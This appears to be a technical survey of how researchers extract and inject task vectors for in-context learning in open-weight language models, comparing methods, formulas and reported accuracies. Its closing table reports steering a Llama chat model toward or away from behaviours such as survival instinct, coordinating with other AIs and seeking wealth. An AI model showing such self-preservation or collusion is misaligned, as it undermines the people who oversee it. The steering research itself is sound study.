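# Methods for extracting a task vector from few-shot demonstrations

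## What a task vector estimates and the choices every method makes

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Given the prompt "hot → cold, up → down, day → night, dark →", a capable model continues with a word such as "light", although the prompt contains no instruction to give opposites. Each completed pair is a demonstration, and the final unanswered word, "dark", is the query. A prompt with k demonstrations is called k-shot, so this one is 3-shot. The prompt "big →" is zero-shot. Without demonstrations to show what the arrow means, the model usually continues with something other than an opposite.

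A task vector stands in for the missing demonstrations. While a model processes the 3-shot prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, some of which carry information about the task. Researchers copy one such list, or combine several, and put the result into the model's computation on "big →", a step called injection. With a good vector, the model now tends to answer "small". *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses this same pair of prompts to introduce the technique, which dates from 2023.

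Injecting a task vector takes almost no computation or memory, whereas the model must either process demonstrations again for every query or keep their intermediate results in memory. Task vectors also offer evidence about how in-context learning works, since their success suggests that the model condenses the demonstrations into something compact. Both uses require access to activations, so nearly all the research concerns models with public weights. This report does not use the term in its older sense, the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the original.

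### The parts of a transformer that the methods use

A transformer, the standard design for language models, splits its prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector of fixed length, its embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer.

Each layer contains two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: at a given token, a head takes a weighted sum over the hidden states of that token and the earlier ones, after a linear transformation. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, is a small network that works on one token at a time. Both add their output to the hidden state and leave the old contents in place. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the update as

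h_l = h_(l−1) + Σ_j a_(l,j) + m_l

where h_l is the hidden state after layer l, a_(l,j) is the output of attention head j in that layer, and m_l is the output of the MLP. The hidden state is therefore a running sum. GPT-J, an open model from 2021 on which much of the early work relied, has 28 layers with 16 heads each. The final hidden state of a token in GPT-J is the sum of 477 vectors: one embedding, 448 head outputs and 28 MLP outputs, each with 4,096 entries.

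The methods rely on this additive structure. Head outputs from different layers are in the same space, so it makes sense to add a few of them together and then add the total to a hidden state somewhere else. A vector added at layer 9 also stays in the sum that every later layer takes as input.

Most of the methods read activations at a separator token, which stands between input and output in every demonstration. The separator is the arrow in the antonym prompt, and other prompts use "A:" or "Sentiment:". The model must predict the answer at each separator, and the prompt ends with one. Because the model predicts the next word from the final hidden state of the last token alone, information about the task must reach that token to affect the answer.

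### The target θ(S)

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, gave the estimation problem its usual form. Let S be the set of demonstrations, x the query, and T([S, x]) the model's output on the full prompt. Their proposal is that

T([S, x]) = f(x; θ(S))

Here θ(S) is a vector computed only from the demonstrations, and f is the same model run on x with θ(S) injected and no demonstrations. Given the query and the vector, the model should answer as it would given the query and the demonstrations.

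This equation is a hypothesis. The arrow token can attend to both S and x at every layer, so the model could in principle combine them in any way. For instance, it might copy the output of the demonstration whose input most resembles x. No short summary of S computed without x could support that. Hendel and colleagues found that the split holds fairly well on 18 simple tasks with one-token answers, where their vector kept roughly 80–90% of few-shot accuracy.

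θ should not depend on the query x, for two reasons. First, a vector that changed with x would, in the simplest case, have to be extracted again for each new query with the demonstrations present, leaving no computational saving. Second, a query-dependent vector may encode the answer instead of the task. The model prepares the word "light" at the arrow after "dark", so a vector read there from a late layer may carry "light" itself and have little to do with opposites in general. It would still appear to work if a researcher tested it on "dark →".

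The usual remedy is a dummy query, which stands in for the real query during extraction. In an example from Hendel and colleagues, the demonstrations are "Apple → Red, Lime → Green" and the real query is "Corn". They first run the model on the demonstrations followed by "Plum →" and save the arrow's hidden state after layer L. They then run the model on "Corn →" alone and, at layer L, replace the arrow's hidden state with the saved one. The later layers get the task from this hidden state and can still attend to the "Corn" token, but they cannot attend to the demonstrations because the second run contains none. Hendel and colleagues also tried the more direct method of blocking the arrow's attention to the query during extraction, but it performed poorly.

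With a dummy query, the saved state no longer reflects the test query "Corn", but it may reflect the dummy "Plum". *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trains small transformers from scratch on synthetic tasks, instead avoids the test query by ending the extraction prompt after the last demonstration's answer. The paper still describes the vectors that arise in ordinary training as often weak and entangled with information from the inputs.

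Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, deliberately make the task vector depend on the query. They fit a linear map that takes a query's zero-shot hidden state and predicts the shift that demonstrations would cause in it. This predicted shift is the linear-map task vector. Once fitted, the map needs no demonstrations, so the method still avoids processing them for each query.

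The phrase "answers as it would" is also ambiguous. Kwon and colleagues take it literally, so the whole distribution over next tokens under injection should match the distribution under the few-shot prompt. They measure the gap as an average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, instead train a vector to raise the probability of the correct label, whatever the few-shot prompt would have produced. When the few-shot model is wrong, a vector that matches its distribution repeats its mistakes, while a vector trained on labels can correct some of them. A method may well do better than others on one goal and worse on the other.

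### The choices that separate the methods

**What to read, and where.** A hidden state contains everything the model has accumulated at a token, including the token's identity and traces of the query as well as the task. Researchers can narrow this down by reading the attention and MLP outputs that are added into the hidden state. Todd and colleagues keep only the attention heads whose outputs most help the model recover the right answer, and sum those heads' mean outputs at the last token into a function vector. In GPT-J they use 10 of the 448 heads. *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) concatenates the attention outputs at a separator token from each of the first L layers into a state vector. *Implicit In-Context Learning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) builds its context vector from attention and MLP outputs at every layer.

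**How to pool the examples.** Hendel and colleagues take their vector from a single prompt. Todd and colleagues average each attention head's output over 100 ten-shot prompts. A state vector can be averaged over the separator tokens within one prompt, where each separator has one more demonstration in its context than the one before. The context vector method runs the model on each demonstration separately and averages the results, so the order of the demonstrations does not affect the vector.

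**What to subtract.** An averaged activation includes whatever any prompt in the same format would produce, and subtracting a baseline is meant to remove it. An in-context vector is built from differences. For word tasks, *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks* (Brumley, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) pairs each question and correct answer with the same question and a random string of one to five words. The vector is the leading principal component of the resulting differences, the direction along which they are strongest. For a linear-map task vector, the baseline is the zero-shot state of the same query. Todd and colleagues subtract nothing from the function vector itself, but they use prompts with shuffled labels as the comparison when choosing attention heads.

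**What to train.** Methods called "training-free" can still use labeled data. Hendel and colleagues pick the layer L by accuracy on a development set, and choosing the heads for a function vector also requires correct answers. Neither step uses gradient descent. Implicit in-context learning uses it to train only four scalars per layer (128 in a 32-layer model), which set how strongly the context vector enters. A learned task vector injected at one layer has one trained number for each entry of the hidden state. Kwon and colleagues fit an entire matrix by ridge regression, which has a closed-form solution.

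**How to inject.** The two basic operations are adding a vector v to a hidden state h_l, which gives h′_l = h_l + v, and overwriting the state, which gives h′_l = v. Only adding preserves what the token already held. Notation can obscure which operation a paper uses. In their work on learned task vectors, Yang and colleagues describe the last-token vector as the few-shot state for a dummy query minus the zero-shot state for the real one, and then add it to the zero-shot state. The zero-shot state cancels, so this is the same as the overwriting used by Hendel and colleagues. Todd and colleagues describe their method similarly, but it produces a different state because they average the last-token few-shot states over many prompts and add that average to the existing state without subtracting anything.

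Implicit in-context learning includes both adding and overwriting as special cases. At each layer, it replaces the attention output a with λā + βa, where ā is the stored mean and λ and β are trained scalars. It does the same to the MLP output, with two separate scalars. Setting λ = β = 1 adds the stored mean to the output, and setting λ = 1 and β = 0 overwrites the output with the mean.

Methods differ as much in where they inject the vector as in the operation they use. *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* (Ding, Shi and Zhang, 2026) sorts earlier methods by whether they act at one layer, at every layer or at selected heads, and by whether the vector's values come from activations or from training. Ding, Shi and Zhang train two vectors and add them to the input embeddings, because they argue that a vector injected at a middle layer cannot affect the computation in earlier layers.

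The table places the five families on these choices. The family of trained methods takes up the last three rows.

| Method | Activation read | Token and layer | Pooling | Baseline subtracted | What is fitted | Injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-token vector | Hidden state | Last token, one layer | One prompt, or mean over prompts | None | Nothing; layer chosen on held-out data | Overwrite or add at one layer |
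| In-context vector | Hidden states of paired texts | All layers | Leading principal component | The contrasting text of each pair | Nothing; strength chosen by search | Add at all layers and tokens |
| Function vector | Outputs of selected heads | Last token, the heads' own layers | Mean over prompts, then sum over heads | None; shuffled prompts guide head choice | Nothing; heads ranked by causal effect | Add at one layer |
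| State vector | Attention outputs | Separator tokens, first L layers | Mean over separators, with optional refinement | None in the basic form | Nothing | Overwrite attention outputs in first L layers |
| Context vector | Attention and MLP outputs | Last token of each demonstration, all layers | Mean over demonstrations | None | Four scalars per layer | Weighted mix at all layers and tokens |
| Learned task vector | None | Not applicable | Loss averaged over training examples | None | The vector itself | Add at chosen layers and tokens |
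| Linear-map task vector | Hidden state | Last token, final layer | Regression over training queries | Zero-shot state of the same query | A matrix | Add at the final layer |

### Bias and variance

Each of these procedures is an estimator in the statistical sense, a rule that turns a sample into a guess at some quantity. The sample is the particular set of demonstrations, their order and the dummy query, and a different sample yields a different vector. Variance measures how widely these vectors scatter around their average, and bias is the distance between that average and the target. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Averaging over n independent prompts divides the variance by n but does not change the bias, so bias has to be reduced some other way.

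The dummy query can introduce both bias and variance. If every extraction prompt ends in "Plum →", every vector contains a trace of "Plum", and averaging the vectors cannot remove this bias. If each prompt ends in a different fruit, the trace varies, and averaging reduces the part specific to each word but leaves whatever the fruits have in common.

No single correct θ exists, because many different vectors could produce the same answers. Distance between vectors is therefore only a rough guide to error, and it is safer to compare outputs. Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task from LLaMA 7B with varied demonstrations and dummy queries, and found that vectors for the same task lie closer together than vectors for different tasks. But Li and colleagues, in the state-vector paper, report that performance with such vectors varies considerably with the demonstrations and the dummy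 query. Brumley and colleagues saw the same with in-context vectors, which had very different effects on the task even with equal numbers of demonstrations and equal strength. Vectors for the same task could be close together and still perform differently if a small displacement can change the answer.

Subtracting a baseline reduces bias by removing a shared component, but it can add variance because the baseline is also a noisy estimate. The variances of the two terms add if they come from unrelated prompts, whereas much of the noise is shared and cancels if they come from the same query with and without demonstrations.

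Some bias may remain whichever extraction rule is used. Dong and colleagues conjecture that an injected vector acts like a single demonstration formed as a linear combination of the original ones. If so, the vector cannot represent some mappings that several separate demonstrations can. They confirmed such failures in practical language models on tasks built to test for them.

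## Averaging the hidden states of the last token

The simplest task vector is a copy of one hidden state. Hendel and colleagues extract and inject it as follows, here for the task of naming a country's capital:

1. Write a prompt of demonstrations followed by a dummy query: "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →".
2. Run the model and save the hidden state of the last arrow after layer L. This is the last-token vector.
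3. Write a second prompt that contains only the real query: "Egypt →".
4. Run the model on this prompt, overwrite the arrow's hidden state after layer L with the saved one, and let the remaining layers produce the answer.
5. Try each L on a development set and keep the most accurate, which tends to lie in the middle of the network.

The arrow in "Egypt →" is only a placeholder. Any other token would work, because step 4 overwrites the arrow's state and there are no later tokens to attend to it.

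### How much accuracy survives

Hendel and colleagues tested this on 18 tasks: manipulating letters (a → b) and short lists, translating single words, changing grammatical form (go → going) and recalling facts. They used seven models, all released by 2023: LLaMA 7B, 13B and 30B, GPT-J, and Pythia 2.8B, 6.9B and 12B. On average, injecting the vector kept about 80–90% of few-shot accuracy, while prompting with the query alone reached only 10–20%.

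The results behind these averages vary widely. In LLaMA 13B, the vector matched the few-shot prompt on gerunds, with both at 96%. In GPT-J, it converted capitals to lower case only 46% of the time and picked the last item of a list 64% of the time, against 100% with demonstrations on both tasks. English-to-Spanish translation in Pythia 2.8B fell from 76% with demonstrations to 26% with the vector. But the vector beat the demonstrations at giving the next letter of the alphabet, by 100% to 86% in GPT-J and by 96% to 76% in Pythia 12B. Perhaps the letters in the demonstrations distract the model, and the vector omits them. A few scores also mean little because the model does well without demonstrations or a vector. LLaMA 30B, for example, picks the first item of a list 96% of the time from the query alone.

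The last point matters more for newer models and for text classification. Kwon and colleagues ran the method with 30 demonstrations on eight classification datasets. They compared only the probabilities of the permitted labels, so random guessing between two labels is right about half the time.

| Model | Query alone | Last-token vector | Few-shot prompt | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
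| Llama 2 13B | 59.15% | 69.40% | 82.97% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.48% | 70.75% | 82.66% | 38% |

In Llama 3.1 8B the vector keeps 86% of few-shot accuracy, similar to the 2023 result, but the query alone already keeps 77%. A better measure is the share of the gap between the query alone and the few-shot prompt that the vector closes, shown in the last column, which is well under half. This share varies by dataset. On DBPedia, where the model sorts encyclopedia entries by topic, the vector raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 69% to 83%, compared with 98% for the few-shot prompt. On Subj, where the model separates subjective from objective sentences, the vector added two points out of a possible 27, and in Llama 2 13B it added nothing.

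### Whether the model relies on this state

Success on "Egypt →" proves that the saved state is enough to trigger the task, but not that the model depends on that state in ordinary few-shot use, where the later layers can also attend to the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues tested this by leaving the demonstrations of one task in the prompt and overwriting the last arrow's state with a vector for a different task that takes the same kind of input.

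| Task demonstrated in the prompt | Task of the injected vector | Accuracy on the demonstrated task, no injection | Accuracy on the injected task, with injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 0.95 | 0.78 |
| Present to past | Present to gerund | 0.96 | 0.95 |

The model mostly performed the injected task, so the layers after L seem to make little use of the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues do not report how often the model fell back on the demonstrated task, so the 22–23% of failures in the first two rows could come from interference by the demonstrations or from ordinary errors of the vector.

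The 50 vectors they extracted per task from LLaMA 7B form one distinct cluster per task in a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional drawing that keeps neighboring points together where possible. Tasks of the same kind, such as translations, lie near each other. Another check treats the vector as if it were a final hidden state and lists the words it would make most likely. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the top 20 include "English" and "translate", neither of which was in the prompt. For the capitals task, the list includes "capital" and "cities", but also "Paris", "Madrid" and "London", so the vector carries some likely answers along with the task. The vectors also work in Pythia 12B, even though the same check there returns mostly single letters and words like "the" and "in".

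### Averaging, adding and subtracting

One refinement is to repeat step 2 with many prompts and average the saved states. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) does this in Llama 3 8B, averaging the state of the final "=" over 100 prompts of 60 demonstrations each, then overwriting with the average. The paper also injects weighted blends of two such averages, for instance one for copying the first number in "12@34=" and one for copying the second. The model then gave substantial probability to both answers, in proportions that shifted with the weights. It also gave more probability to irrelevant answers than it did after a prompt that mixed demonstrations of both tasks. These results are some evidence that averaging states is reasonable, but a blend is not a perfect substitute for a state that the model produced itself.

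Todd and colleagues add their average to the query's state instead of overwriting it. This has a drawback, which is easiest to see with small numbers.

As a toy example, suppose hidden states have only two entries. Every state has a generic part, (10, 0), and demonstrations add a task part, (0, 2). The few-shot state is therefore (10, 2), and the query-only state is (10, 0).

| Injection | Calculation | Result | Task entry after normalization |
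|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite with the raw average | (10, 2) | (10, 2) | 0.20 |
| Add the raw average | (10, 0) + (10, 2) | (20, 2) | 0.10 |
| Add the difference | (10, 0) + [(10, 2) − (10, 0)] | (10, 2) | 0.20 |

The task entry is 2 in every result, but the model normalizes the hidden state before passing it to an attention head or MLP. In this example, normalizing means dividing the vector by its length. Overwriting gives (10, 2), which has length √104 ≈ 10.2, so the task entry becomes 2/10.2 ≈ 0.20. Adding gives (20, 2), which has length √404 ≈ 20.1, so the task entry becomes 2/20.1 ≈ 0.10. Adding the raw average doubles the generic part, which roughly halves the task part's share of the next component's input.

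Adding the raw average with more strength only partly fixes this. Adding c copies of it gives (10 + 10c, 2c), whose normalized task entry approaches 0.20 as c grows but never exceeds it. Adding the difference twice gives (10, 4), with a normalized task entry of 0.37. A difference, unlike a raw average, can therefore strengthen the task beyond what real demonstrations would produce.

The toy example leaves out the query, and here the three options really do diverge. Overwriting destroys whatever the arrow's state held about the real query. Adding a difference keeps it, provided that the difference comes from other queries. Horiba, Cho and Yakoh (2026), in *Task Vectors Can Be Linearly Decomposed into Interpretable and Controllable Components*, compute it this way. They take a query xᵢ, subtract its query-only state from its state after demonstrations S, and average over N = 256 queries:

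v = (1/N) Σᵢ [h(S, xᵢ) − h(xᵢ)]

Adding v to the state of a new query x gives h(x) + v, which equals the average few-shot state plus h(x) minus the average query-only state. Adding v therefore has the same result as overwriting h(x) with the average few-shot state and then adding back what is particular to the new query.

### What averaging leaves behind

Jorgensen, Cope and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring*, set out the problem of the generic part in one line. They write each activation xᵢ from a set of texts that share some behavior as

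xᵢ = αᵢf + b + vᵢ

Here f is the direction for the behavior, αᵢ is its strength in text i, b is an offset common to all the model's activations, and vᵢ is noise particular to the text. If the noise terms are independent and have mean zero, they average out over many texts, but averaging does not reduce b, so the mean approaches αf + b. The words of the demonstrations, their order and the dummy query are noise of this kind as long as they vary from prompt to prompt.

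The offset can obscure everything else in the average. Jorgensen and colleagues averaged the activations of GPT-2 XL over fantasy, science-fiction and sports stories, and listed the words closest to each average. The top five were the same for all three genres, beginning with "unthinkable", "enormous" and "massive". After they subtracted the model's mean activation on ordinary training text, the fantasy list became "enchanted, mystical, magical" and the sports list included "victorious" and "triumph".

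They call this subtraction mean-centring, and tested it on Todd and colleagues' averages in GPT-J. Across six tasks, adding the raw average at layer 15 gave 29.2% accuracy on zero-shot prompts, and the centred average gave 45.7%. Most of the gain came from naming capitals and translating into French, and the other four tasks improved slightly. The results are messier than in the toy example, because centring did not help at every layer and the size of the offset did not predict where it would. The choice of layer also mattered about as much as the subtraction. At layer 9, Todd and colleagues had got only 9.5% from the raw average on the same six tasks, compared with 5.5% with no injection.

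The raw average still contains some task information. Todd and colleagues also added it to prompts whose demonstrations had shuffled labels, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 79.5%. These prompts already show the format and the kind of answer wanted, which may be much of what a query without demonstrations lacks.

Which baseline to subtract is a separate decision. *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors* (2024), like Jorgensen and colleagues, subtracts the mean over a sample of general text, here taken from GPT-2's training data. That removes what all text has in common but leaves whatever is common to few-shot prompts, such as the effect of a long run of arrows and line breaks. Horiba and colleagues' query-only state removes more because it comes from a prompt with the same query and final arrow. That prompt has no examples before the query, however, so both subtractions leave any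 part of the state that reflects the presence of a list rather than the task, such as antonyms.

### Cleaning the vector with sparse features

Later work tries to sort the contents of the averaged vector instead of subtracting a baseline from it. One tool is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Its encoder gives each direction, or feature, a weight, with most weights being zero, and its decoder adds up the weighted features to rebuild the activation. Many features are active on a recognizable kind of text, so the list of active features can describe the activation.

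Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning* that passing the task vector through such an autoencoder and reading off the features works badly. At layer 12 of Google's Gemma 1 2B, the autoencoder produced more than ten active features on average, most of them irrelevant to the task, and the rebuilt vector had noticeably less effect than the original. This is partly because the autoencoder was trained on individual hidden states, whereas the task vector is an average of many.

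Difference vectors also have this problem. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) reports that vectors made by subtraction are much shorter than ordinary activations and lack components that ordinary activations nearly always have. For example, the model's activations on random prompts were strongly negative along one feature, and the subtraction cancelled this. Scaling the vector up restores its length but not the missing components. Subtraction therefore makes the vector harder to interpret, even though it helps injection.

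Kharlapenko and colleagues get around this by using the autoencoder's weights only as a starting point:

1. Average the arrow states over a batch of 16-shot prompts, and encode the average to get feature weights θ.
2. Decode θ into a vector and add it to the arrow's state in 24 zero-shot prompts.
3. Compute the loss: the negative log-probability of the correct answers plus λ‖θ‖₁, a penalty on the total size of the weights.
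4. Adjust θ by gradient descent, and stop once the number of active features has not changed for 50 steps.

In Gemma 1 2B this takes 100–200 steps, or about 40 seconds. The penalty drives useless weights to zero, and the first term of the loss preserves the useful ones. Across Gemma 1 2B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and Microsoft's Phi-3, cleaning removed 50–80% of the active features while keeping the vector's effect on the loss, and often it improved the loss. Because step 3 uses correct answers and step 4 uses gradients, the cleaned vector is partly trained, and some of the improvement may come from training rather than from removing useless features. The results are also in terms of loss, which doesn't measure how many more answers the model gets right.

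Some of the surviving features are active in ordinary text just before the model completes an instance of the task. One antonym feature is active on "and" in "hot and cold", before the second word of the pair appears. In few-shot prompts, about 90% of the activation of such features falls on the arrows. Adding just one of them to a zero-shot prompt usually helps only one task, except in groups like the translation tasks, which share features. The effects were much less specific when Kharlapenko and colleagues subtracted the features from full few-shot prompts. Other tasks suffered as well, and features with no clear link to a task had large effects.

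### Splitting the vector into two roles

Horiba and colleagues divide the vector differently, without an autoencoder. For classification, they use an older distinction between recognizing the task (knowing that the answer should be "positive" or "negative") and learning the mapping (choosing correctly between the two). They define a direction for each using the unembedding matrix, which has one row per token and turns the final hidden state into a score for every token. The recognition direction is the sum of the rows for the permitted labels, so moving along it raises all their scores together. The mapping direction is the correct label's row minus the average of the other labels' rows.

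They project the averaged difference vector onto these directions to get a recognition part and a mapping part, and whatever is left over is the residual. Then they reweight:

u = α · (recognition part) + β · (mapping part) + residual

Setting α = β = 1 gives back the original vector. Horiba and colleagues search for better values between 0 and 2 with Bayesian optimization, which uses the results so far to choose the next values to try. Each search takes 42 trials. Before injecting u, they rescale it to the length of the hidden state they add it to, so that any gain comes from its direction and not its length. The table gives accuracy on 500 new examples per task, for vectors extracted with four demonstrations per label.

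| Task | Llama 3.2 1B, original → reweighted | Llama 3.1 8B, original → reweighted |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 80.4% → 82.8% | 69.8% → 85.0% |
| Subj (subjective or objective) | 48.8% → 67.8% | 58.4% → 64.4% |
| Financial PhraseBank (financial sentiment) | 60.4% → 63.4% | 61.0% → 62.8% |
| AG News (news topics) | 59.0% → 63.2% | 57.6% → 67.6% |

All eight gains are positive, but they probably overstate how much reweighting helps. Horiba and colleagues chose the layer where the reweighted vector did best and tested the original vector at that same layer, where it may have performed far below its own best. The Subj figures for the 1B model may also be unreliable, since the paper prints identical figures for a vector made from an instruction instead of demonstrations. In a separate comparison, they used the original vector's best layer and found that splitting the vector along random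 directions improved accuracy too. The meaningful directions had a clear advantage over random ones for vectors made from instructions, but a smaller one for vectors made from demonstrations. On a harder Japanese task about implied commitments and refusals in financial replies, reweighting helped the 1B model in its later layers and had almost no effect on the 8B model.

On SST-2 and Subj, injecting the recognition part alone changed how strongly the models preferred the labels to all other words, but hardly affected the choice between the labels. Injecting the mapping part changed both.

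The two largest gains in the table, 19.0 points on Subj and 15.2 on SST-2, both come from injection at the model's last layer. Only the conversion to token scores follows that layer, so a fixed vector there shifts the scores of every query in much the same way. It can raise the labels above other words or correct a bias toward one label, but it cannot help the model distinguish a good review from a bad one. In those two cases, reweighting looks more like calibration of the output than a better summary of the demonstrations. The 10-point gain on AG News in the 8B model is stronger evidence for the decomposition, because the vector is injected at layer 16 of 32, which leaves half the layers to use it.

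## Principal components and mean differences of paired demonstrations

An in-context vector comes from comparing the input of each demonstration with its output, so it doesn't require a prompt full of demonstrations, as a last-token vector does. Sheng Liu, Haotian Ye, Lei Xing and James Zou introduced the method in 2023, mainly for open-ended writing tasks. *Fractional Reasoning via Latent Steering Vectors Improves Inference Time Compute* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restates it with formulas, and Brumley and colleagues reimplemented it in Llama 2 7B.

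### How to extract and inject an in-context vector

Suppose the task is to make rude sentences polite, and one demonstration turns "Shut up and sit down" into "Please take a seat".

1. Run the model on the input xᵢ alone, and then on the output yᵢ alone.
2. From each run, save the last token's hidden state at every layer, and join these states into one long vector, h(xᵢ) or h(yᵢ). In Llama 2 7B, with 32 layers of 4,096 entries, it has 131,072 entries.
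3. Subtract the input from the output: dᵢ = h(yᵢ) − h(xᵢ).
4. Do this for all k demonstrations, and find the vector w of length 1 that maximizes (1/k) Σᵢ (w · dᵢ)². This is the in-context vector.
5. For a new query, add αw to the hidden states of every token, with each layer receiving its own stretch of w. The number α sets the strength.
6. Rescale the altered states to their original length, so that later layers receive inputs of the usual size.

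The pairs need not be demonstrations. Liu and colleagues use the same mathematics problem twice, once after an instruction to reason step by step and once after an instruction to answer directly. They justify adding a vector by looking at what a prompt does to attention. Let A_query be the attention output when the query's tokens attend only to each other, and A_prompt the output when they attend only to the prompt. With both present, the output is a mixture:

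A_full = g · A_query + (1 − g) · A_prompt

where g is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the attention weights. Subtracting A_query from both sides gives the shift that the prompt causes:

A_full − A_query = (1 − g)(A_prompt − A_query)

The model determines the size of this shift, whereas α lets the user choose it. Because g, A_query and A_prompt all change with the query, a fixed vector can only approximate the shift. The approximation is also indirect in the original method, since the model never processes a demonstration and a query together. The vector represents how polite sentences differ from rude ones, and the method relies on this difference resembling the shift that a prompt of demonstrations would produce.

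### Three ways to take a principal component

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. The first, or leading, component is the direction with the largest variance. Ordinary PCA subtracts the mean from all the vectors before it starts, but the formula in step 4 does not. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, a Python toolkit for making such vectors, give the same uncentred formula. The choice matters a great deal here, because the quantity in step 4 splits into two parts:

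(1/k) Σᵢ (w · dᵢ)² = (variance of the differences along w) + (w · m)²

Here m is the mean of the differences dᵢ. Uncentred PCA scores a direction partly by how well it aligns with m. Centred PCA scores directions only by variance, so it ignores the shift common to all the pairs, which is what the vector is supposed to capture.

Researchers also apply PCA to the states themselves. EasySteer, a steering toolkit by Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), includes a version that subtracts from each state the midpoint of its pair, cᵢ = [h(xᵢ) + h(yᵢ)]/2. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) also test PCA on all the states pooled.

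| Variant | Vectors analyzed | What the leading component maximizes |
|---|---|---|
| Differences, uncentred | dᵢ | Variance of the differences + (w · m)² |
| Differences, centred | dᵢ − m | Variance of the differences |
| Centred pairs | h(yᵢ) − cᵢ and h(xᵢ) − cᵢ | The same as uncentred differences |
| Pooled states | All h(xᵢ) and h(yᵢ), minus their overall mean | Average variance within the inputs and within the outputs + (w · m)²/4 |

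The third row holds because subtracting each pair's midpoint leaves dᵢ/2 for the output and −dᵢ/2 for the input. These average to zero, so centring them again changes nothing, and their squared projections are proportional to those of dᵢ.

Random pairing has a similar effect. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of steering methods, describes a procedure that shuffles all the states, pairs them at random and takes the principal component of the differences, each scaled to length 1. The positive text comes first in some pairs and the negative text in others, so the shift between them appears as variance and survives centring. The paper also defines a PCA baseline that uses only the centred positive states, so it has no information about what separates positive from negative texts.

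Principal component analysis of pooled states works only when the shift is larger than the ordinary variation between texts. The shift was large enough in an analysis by Ding and colleagues, who pooled final-layer states with and without their learned vectors. The first component explained half the variance and had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the difference between the two means, so the two methods gave practically the same direction. However, the shift is easier to find when a learned vector changes every prompt in a similar way than when sentences differ in topic and length as well as politeness.

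PCA doesn't determine the sign of the direction w. Because the projections are squared, w and −w score equally, and the software may return either. With the wrong sign, a vector meant to make text more polite would make it ruder. Xu and colleagues fix this by projecting the positive and negative states onto w and comparing the averages. If the positive average is lower, they replace w with −w. For paired data, this amounts to checking that w · m is positive, where m is the mean difference. The check is reliable when w lies close to m, but little better than chance when the two are nearly at right angles.

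### A worked example

For example, three pairs might have the differences (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0). They share a shift of 3 in the first entry, and the second entry is noise. The mean difference is (3, 0). The table gives the sum of the squared projections onto each axis, with and without centring.

| Direction | Uncentred | Centred |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 | 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 | 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 |

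Uncentred PCA returns (1, 0), which has the right direction but length 1, so α must be 3 to recover the full shift. Centred PCA first subtracts the mean (3, 0) from the differences, leaving (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 0). It then returns (0, 1), which has no component along the shared shift. The sign check cannot help, because (0, 1) · (3, 0) = 0.

Uncentred PCA also fails if the noise is large enough. With differences of (3, 10), (3, −10) and (3, 0), the sums of squares are 27 along the first axis and 200 along the second, so centred and uncentred PCA both return (0, 1). The mean difference is still (3, 0).

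### The argument for the mean difference

Im and Li turn this into a general argument. They look for the fixed vector v that, added to each negative state h₋, brings it as close as possible to its positive partner h₊. Their measure of error is the average squared distance

E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The mean difference E[h₊ − h₋] is the fixed vector v that minimizes the expected squared error E‖h₊ − (h₋ + v)‖². This error is convex in v, and its gradient, 2v − 2E[h₊ − h₋], is zero only when v is the mean difference. If every positive state equals its negative partner plus the same vector v*, the mean difference recovers v* exactly, in both direction and length.

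Im and Li say that the first principal component of the differences is undefined in that ideal case, because identical differences have no variance. This is true only of centred PCA. The formula for in-context vectors uses uncentred PCA, which would return v* scaled to length 1. Their objection still holds in part, because a principal component has the wrong length and may follow noise instead of the shift.

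The theorem is limited because it concerns distance between hidden states, while users care about the model's output. It also assumes the true average over all pairs, but five demonstrations give only a noisy estimate of it.

Im and Li then compared the methods at layer 13 of a 7B Llama chat model. They used two-option multiple-choice questions about seven behaviors, so random guessing would match the behavior half the time. The two texts in a pair contained the same question and ended in different answer letters. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the behavior after they added or subtracted each vector. A good vector should give a high percentage when added and a low one when subtracted.

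| Behavior | Mean difference: added / subtracted | Component of differences: added / subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 / 10 | 48 / 18 |
| Accepting correction | 90 / 16 | 68 / 48 |
| One-boxing (in Newcomb's problem) | 64 / 24 | 48 / 40 |
| Refusing requests | 90 / 20 | 64 / 64 |
| Awareness of being an AI | 80 / 12 | 32 / 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 / 18 | 58 / 30 |
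| Seeking wealth | 62 / 28 | 56 / 48 |

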